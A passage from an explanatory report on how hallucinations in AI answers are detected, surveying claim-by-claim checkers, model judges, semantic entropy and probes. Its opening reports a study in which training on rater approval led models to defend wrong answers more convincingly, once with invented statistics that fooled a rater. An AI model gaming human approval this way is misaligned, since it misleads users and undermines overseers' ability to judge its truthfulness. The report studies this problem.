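| Passages, general user preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Passages, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which raters caught easily. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent. In one case it supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with invented statistics, including a gain of $16 billion a year for the US economy. The rater agreed and gave the statistics as a reason; their precision made the fabrication look like research, as in Illingworth's summary.

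The study has limits. The models were small even for 2024, and the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, too long for most people to read properly in three minutes. More careful raters might have caught more errors. The reward for programs came from automated tests chosen to imitate what people check, so that row does not strictly show the effect of human feedback. But the people whose ratings were used for the second row had no time limit, and training on their ratings still made wrong answers more convincing.

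Wen and colleagues also trained models with correctness as the reward. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled raters far less often. This suggests that the problem came from what the training rewarded, not from further training itself. A developer who trains a model on raters' approval therefore can't use approval from similar raters as independent evidence that the model has become more truthful.

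### When fluency is a reasonable cue

It can be reasonable to trust a statement because it is easy to process. Reber and Unkelbach argue that fluency is a reliable sign of truth if most of the statements a person has encountered are true, because familiar statements are easier to process. Silva and colleagues add that a fact has one true version and many false ones, so people will probably encounter the true version more often than any particular false one. *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* makes a similar case with a formal model, in which giving repeated statements more credence improves accuracy if the source usually tells the truth but sometimes makes errors.

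Bayes' theorem shows where the argument can fail for AI answers:

odds that a fluent statement is true = odds that any statement is true × *P*(fluent | true) / *P*(fluent | false).

Suppose nine statements in ten are true, so the odds that a statement is true are 9 to 1. If true statements are twice as likely to be fluent as false ones, the odds for a fluent statement rise to 18 to 1, or about 95%. But a language model can write true and false statements equally fluently, because its training favours likely text. If true and false statements are equally likely to be fluent, the odds stay at 9 to 1. Someone who believes every fluent answer will still be right nine times in ten, but can't use fluency to tell which answers are false.

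Knowing the subject gives readers some protection. In the experiments in *Truth feels easy*, people judged true statements easier to read than false ones only when they knew which were true. A false answer may therefore feel slightly wrong to an expert but read smoothly to everyone else. Still, Ye and colleagues cite studies in which repetition made false statements more believable even to people who knew the relevant facts.

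People can also learn to distrust fluency. Reber and Unkelbach describe an experiment in which the easy-to-read statements shown during training were always false. Participants who got feedback on their answers later judged hard-to-read statements more likely to be true. Readers of AI answers seldom get that feedback unless they look for it. Illingworth estimates that opening a source and checking a figure takes about two minutes, and Liu and colleagues' raters needed about four minutes to rate an answer and check all its citations.

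## Which checks test truth, and how well do they work?

The most useful checks split an answer into single claims and compare each one with outside evidence. On difficult material, the best automated versions are right about four times in five. Most of them test whether a text supports a claim, so a pass is evidence of truth only if that text is reliable and up to date. Other methods use no outside evidence. For example, asking a model the same question several times can reveal that it is guessing, but a consistent answer can still be wrong.

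### Checking a reply claim by claim

Suppose the chatbot of Ostwick Ferries, the invented company, tells a customer: "The refund deadline for foot passengers is 72 hours before departure, and there is a £5 fee. Passengers with cars must cancel a week ahead. The money arrives within 5 to 10 working days."

The checker splits this reply into atomic claims and rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone. "There is a £5 fee" becomes "Ostwick Ferries charges foot passengers £5 for a refund", because nobody could look up the original without knowing which fee it referred to. The checker then searches for evidence on each claim and labels the claim as supported, contradicted or not addressed by that evidence.

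| Claim | Evidence found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The deadline for foot passengers is 72 hours before departure | The current terms give 72 hours | Supported |
| Foot passengers pay £5 for a refund | The current terms charge no fee | Contradicted |
| Passengers with cars must cancel a week ahead | The current terms give one week | Supported |
| The money arrives within 5 to 10 working days | Nothing on timing | Not addressed |

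A useful report lists the two failures separately because they need different responses. The company should correct the fee, and someone should either find out how long refunds take or delete that sentence. A score of 50% doesn't identify either failure, and adding six correct details, such as the company's address, would raise it to 80%.

The verdicts also depend on what the search finds. If it returned only the terms from before March 2025, the checker would accept the false £5 fee and reject the correct 72-hour deadline.

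### FActScore and what replaced it

This way of scoring long answers became popular through Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*. Earlier evaluators usually judged whole sentences, but a ChatGPT sentence contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of its sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. For a reply *y* and a trusted source *C*, the score is

*f*(*y*) = (claims in *y* that *C* supports) / (all claims in *y*),

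averaged over the questions that the model does not decline to answer. A model can therefore raise its score by writing less or by declining more often.

Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people, and paid freelancers to check each claim against Wikipedia. On average, Wikipedia supported 42.5% of the claims in an InstructGPT biography, 58.3% in a ChatGPT biography and 71.5% in one from Perplexity AI, which could search the web. ChatGPT's average fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. All three systems are long out of date, but researchers still use the method.

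The score depends on three assumptions: that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. The last assumption fails for Ostwick's archive. Biographies and Wikipedia fit all three fairly well, but even there an unsupported claim could be true. When the researchers examined 30 of Perplexity's unsupported claims, seven had failed mainly because Wikipedia left out something readers would expect it to include, such as an actor's donations to charity. Wikipedia was wrong in one case, and the freelancers were wrong in three.

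An automated version came within 2% of the human scores. That figure compares overall scores for a system, where wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims can cancel out, so it doesn't show how often the software judges individual claims correctly.

FActScore's claim extraction works only for biographies, according to *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026). A successor called SAFE handles other subjects by searching the web, and adds steps that clarify vague references and drop irrelevant claims. Critics found that SAFE also dropped many claims it should have checked. Their alternative, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes another method, FaStFact, which runs fewer searches when the model is already confident and reads longer stretches of each document. *EAVer* (2026) trains one agent to group claims, search, reuse evidence and reach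 a verdict.

Current checks often combine sources of evidence. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) runs four claim-by-claim methods on GPT-5.4 and gives each one both the original document and web pages, whereas Xu and colleagues checked Google's overviews against only the cited pages. With the added web evidence, a method can recognise a true addition that the document lacks, but a summary can now pass without having kept to its document.

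### Claims that need a whole document

Many of these methods use only the short extracts that a search engine returns, which often isn't enough to check technical claims. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them on 621 sentences from long AI-written research reports. SAFE gave the right verdict on 55.9% and VeriScore on 52.5%. Accepting every sentence would have been more accurate than using either method, since about 60% were supported. SAFE correctly labelled only 41% of the supported sentences, because methods of this kind tend to label a claim "unsupported" when a search finds nothing.

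The researchers' own agent finds whole documents, summarises them, and then asks follow-up questions about details the summaries leave out. Its accuracy was 83.4% with GPT-4.1 and 87.2% with GPT-5. With GPT-4.1, it cost $1.16 per claim. Checking ten related claims together reduced the cost to $0.21 per claim but lowered accuracy to 76.3%.

These figures may favour the agent, because it helped to make the answer key. Over three rounds, experts revised the key when an AI checker disagreed with it and offered better evidence. In two of those rounds, the checker was a version of the same agent. On two outside datasets, the agent agreed with the existing labels 84.6% and 82.0% of the time, which suggests that any advantage was small. Huang and colleagues re-examined the disagreements and raised those figures to 94.7% and 93.0%. But checking only the disagreements can only raise the score, because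 it leaves out cases where the agent and the label agree but are both wrong.

The experts, PhD-level specialists checking reports in their own fields, also had trouble, even though they knew that the material included hidden tests. They judged 60.8% of 143 hidden claims with known answers correctly and got 56 wrong. Only 23 of the claims were sound, so they must have accepted at least 33 of the 120 planted errors. After three rounds of reviewing an AI checker's evidence, their accuracy rose to 90.9%. People seem to be much better at judging evidence put in front of them than at finding it in a long report.

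### Who decides whether the evidence supports a claim?

Once a system has a claim and some evidence, it can compare them using an entailment model, a model judge, or a checker trained on examples of supported and unsupported answers or summaries.

The best-known trained checker is HHEM, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model, made by the software company Vectara. Vectara argues that model judges are slow and expensive, and that a model may be too lenient towards text from a similar model. The company has a product to promote, but its staff also helped publish an unflattering comparison, *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025), which tested checkers on four collections of summaries with human labels. The table gives each checker's balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported summaries it accepted and the share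 of unsupported ones it flagged. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Decider | Type | Average of four collections | FaithBench only |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | Trained checker, very small | 65.8% | 52.6% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck | Trained checker, larger | 73.5% | 55.7% |
| o3-mini | Model judge | 76.2% | 63.3% |
| GPT-4o | Model judge | 77.4% | 62.5% |

Judging claim by claim raised HHEM's average slightly, to 67.1%, while GPT-4o's fell to 73.0%. The instructions to GPT-4o also changed, so splitting the text into claims may not have caused its drop. Even if splitting finds no more errors, it shows where they are.

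FaithBench is the hardest of the four collections by design. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, selected summaries on which popular checkers disagreed, then had 11 annotators mark the doubtful passages. The annotators, mostly specialists in hallucination detection, distinguished three kinds:

- unwanted: the source contradicts the passage, or neither the source nor general knowledge supports it
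- benign: the source does not support the passage, but general knowledge or common sense does
- questionable: people could reasonably disagree about whether it is a hallucination

In the original test, the best checker, GPT-4-Turbo, had a balanced accuracy of 58%, and an entailment model called True-NLI scored 51%. These figures understate how well checkers do on ordinary summaries, because the test left out easy cases and some of the tested checkers, including True-NLI, had been used to help select the hard ones. The human labels are also imperfect. Before annotators discussed their decisions, their agreement was sometimes no better than chance. Afterwards it reached 0.75 (1 is perfect agreement) for the clear cases but stayed low for the borderline ones.

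Tamber and colleagues improved on these results with FaithJudge. Each article in FaithBench has summaries by ten models, so before the judge assessed one summary, they showed it the other nine with the annotators' notes. With o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy on the clear cases rose to 84%, compared with 69% at best without the notes. The judge caught 322 of 396 unwanted summaries and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 sound ones. When they added the benign and questionable summaries and counted them as unsupported, balanced accuracy was 78%.

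FaithJudge needs human notes on the same article, so it can compare language models on a fixed set of texts but can't check a reply about a document that nobody has annotated. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists hallucination rates, meaning rates of unsupported output, ranging from 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.7% for Qwen2.5-72B. Newer models have since replaced both. Vectara has launched a harder version of its own leaderboard for newer models.

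### What the judge is asked to decide

For current model judges, the wording of the instructions can matter more than the choice of model. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) collected 900 answers by three small models to questions with short reference answers. A person who could consult outside sources labelled an answer false if it contradicted the reference or contained an untrue specific claim. The researchers then gave model judges two sets of instructions, one asking whether the reference supported the answer and one asking whether the answer was factually correct.

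The table shows agreement with the human labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance-level agreement. The ranges cover results for the three models that wrote the answers. A second person labelled 300 of the answers and agreed with the first labeller at a kappa of 0.81.

| Judge | Asked about support | Asked about correctness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.02–0.31 | 0.62–0.78 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.69–0.74 | 0.71–0.76 |
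| GPT-5-mini | 0.19–0.53 | 0.63–0.77 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.23–0.37 | 0.22–0.47 |

GPT-5.4 flagged 144 of one model's 147 correct answers when asked whether the reference supported them, and 40 when asked whether they were correct. It was following its instructions in the first case, because a reference of a few words doesn't support the extra details in a longer answer, even if they are true. For the same reason, an entailment model with a standard threshold agreed with the human labels barely better than chance, at 0.03 to 0.05. CAP, the entailment score that Yotkova and colleagues proposed, also has difficulty with true additions.

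The second set of instructions comes closer to testing truth, but when the reference doesn't cover a claim, the judge presumably relies on its training, which may be wrong or out of date. Valjakka and colleagues also relied mainly on one person's labels, and the answers they used came from small, older models whose mistakes may be easier to spot.

Even a fairly accurate judge raises many false alarms when most answers are right. On Llama-3-8B's answers, GPT-5.4 missed about 10% of the false ones and wrongly flagged about 12% of the correct ones. If 100 of 1,000 answers were false, a judge with those error rates would flag 90 false answers and 108 correct ones, so more than half of the flagged answers would be correct. About ten of the roughly 800 unflagged answers would be false. In Sinha's test, a cheaper judge missed a third of the unsupported answers.

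### Good results that do not carry over

A checker that works on one dataset may fail on another. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of hallucination measure with human labels on five sets of responses. GPT-4 as a judge was the most consistent, with an average agreement of 0.74 on a scale where guessing gives a little over 0.5. A classifier trained on dialogue scored 0.83 on one set of dialogues and 0.49 on another. A version of BERTScore that compares the response with its source ranged from 0.43 to 0.83.

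Two of the measures looked accurate on two of the sets only because they classed every response as hallucinated, and most of the responses in those sets were hallucinated.

Kulkarni and colleagues also applied the measures to new answers from 37 language models. The measures often gave conflicting results on whether larger models hallucinated less. Some of the measures must therefore be misleading, but nobody labelled these answers by hand, so we can't tell which ones. The study also predates today's judges, so its best result doesn't show how well they work.

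### Asking the same question again

When no evidence is available, software can still test whether a model gives a stable answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample about ten answers to one question and group those that mean the same. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, so "It's Paris" and "France's capital is Paris" count as one. Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers are spread over the groups:

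SE = −Σ *P*(*c*) ln *P*(*c*),

where *P*(*c*) is the probability that the model gives an answer from group *c*. If the model's probabilities are not available, the share of sampled answers in each group works about as well.

Suppose somebody asks a model ten times in which year the Tarnwick Bridge opened to lorries. The right answer is 2019.

| Ten sampled answers | Calculation | Semantic entropy |
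|---|---|---|
| Five "2019", three "2016", two "2021" | −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) | 1.03 |
| Nine "2019", one "2016" | −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) | 0.33 |
| Ten "2019" | −(1 ln 1) | 0 |
| Ten "2016" | −(1 ln 1) | 0 |

The first row should trigger a warning. The last row is wrong every time and looks exactly as safe as the row above it.

Across 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 for detecting wrong answers, compared with 0.69 for a version that counted each different wording as a different answer. Semantic entropy can raise false alarms. When a model sometimes gave the full date on which a British television service launched and sometimes only the year, the method put the answers in separate groups, because the year alone does not entail the full date.

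Farquhar and colleagues state that the method is meant to catch arbitrary errors and does not help when a model is consistently wrong. RAG can make a model consistently wrong. If the search keeps returning Ostwick's old terms, all ten answers may give the 24-hour deadline. The precaution that Kalai and colleagues tested, withholding an answer when two attempts disagree, also misses consistent errors.

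### Errors that a model repeats every time

Larger models do not seem to make fewer errors that repeat across samples. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) counted a wrong answer as self-consistent if 15 further samples all had the same meaning. Across nine models from the Qwen and Llama families, errors that varied between samples became much rarer as model size increased, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly.

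Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on the varying errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on the self-consistent ones. The low scores on self-consistent errors follow almost from the definition, because the researchers selected errors on which the samples agreed. Agreement puts entropy at or near zero, and no correct answer can have an entropy below zero. Methods that don't rely on agreement also did worse on self-consistent errors, which is more informative. For example, asking the model whether its own answer was true gave an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.85 on varying errors and 0.53 to 0.75 on self-consistent ones.

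A second model can help, because different models often repeat different mistakes. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B consistently gave the same wrong answer, Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. Tan and colleagues trained a small classifier, called a probe, on a second model's internal computations as it processed the answer, and combined it with a probe on the first model. On repeated errors in a dataset the probes hadn't trained on, this raised the AUROC from 0.69–0.79 to 0.79–0.88. Two models can still share a popular misconception or use the same outdated page, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a reliable source.

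### Reading a model's internal state

Probes look promising because a model's internal numbers might reveal an error that isn't apparent from its wording. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler explanation for some of the good results. RAGTruth contains three tasks, one of which is turning structured business data into text. Llama-2 7B produced unsupported content in 86% of its responses to that task, against 46% of its summaries. A rule that flagged every response to the data task and nothing else had an AUROC of 0.71, while ReDeEP, a leading detector, reached 0.73. Much of ReDeEP's success could therefore come from recognising the task.

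When the researchers trained detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on another dataset, SQuAD, the AUROCs fell to between 0.48 and 0.55, about the level of guessing. But in the tests by Tan and colleagues, probes trained on science questions and tested on trivia, or the reverse, still reached 0.86 to 0.92 on varying errors. Both datasets consist of short factual questions, whereas RAGTruth mixes very different tasks. A company that wants to use such a detector would have to test it on its own questions and documents, using human labels.

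### From support to truth

Huang and colleagues point out that a cited source may be outdated, disputed or selectively chosen, so they check claims against the wider literature. Earlier work cited in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) found that the choice of evidence affects the verdict even when the claim and the checker stay the same.

Good evidence for the refund deadline is the terms in force on the day the passenger booked. If the current page contains a typing error, the checker needs a separate record, such as the rule in the booking system or a confirmation from the company. Copies of the page on travel websites would add no evidence, because they repeat its error.

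| Check | What it compares | Errors it can catch | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity score | An answer with a reference or documents, by closeness in meaning | Answers about the wrong subject | Many wrong names, numbers and negations |
| Entailment model | One text with another, in a given direction | Contradictions and missing support | Errors in the evidence; it also rejects true additions |
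| Trained checker, such as HHEM | An answer with its source document | Many unsupported statements | Errors in the document and many subtle distortions |
| Model judge with a reference | An answer with the reference and, if asked about correctness, the judge's own knowledge | Contradictions and falsehoods the judge recognises | Wrong references and false details the judge does not recognise |
| Claim-by-claim check with a search | Each claim with the evidence found for it | Specific wrong or invented details | Claims lost in the splitting, and errors repeated in the sources |
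| Semantic entropy | Several answers from one model with one another | Guesses that change from sample to sample | Errors the model repeats every time |
| Second model | One model's answer with another model's assessment | Many errors peculiar to the first model | Misconceptions that both models share |
| Internal-state detector | A model's internal numbers with patterns from labelled examples | Errors like those in its training data | Often, errors in a new kind of task |
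| Person with reliable, current and independent sources | Each claim with the best available evidence | Outdated rules and mistakes in a single document | Oversights, and questions the sources do not settle |
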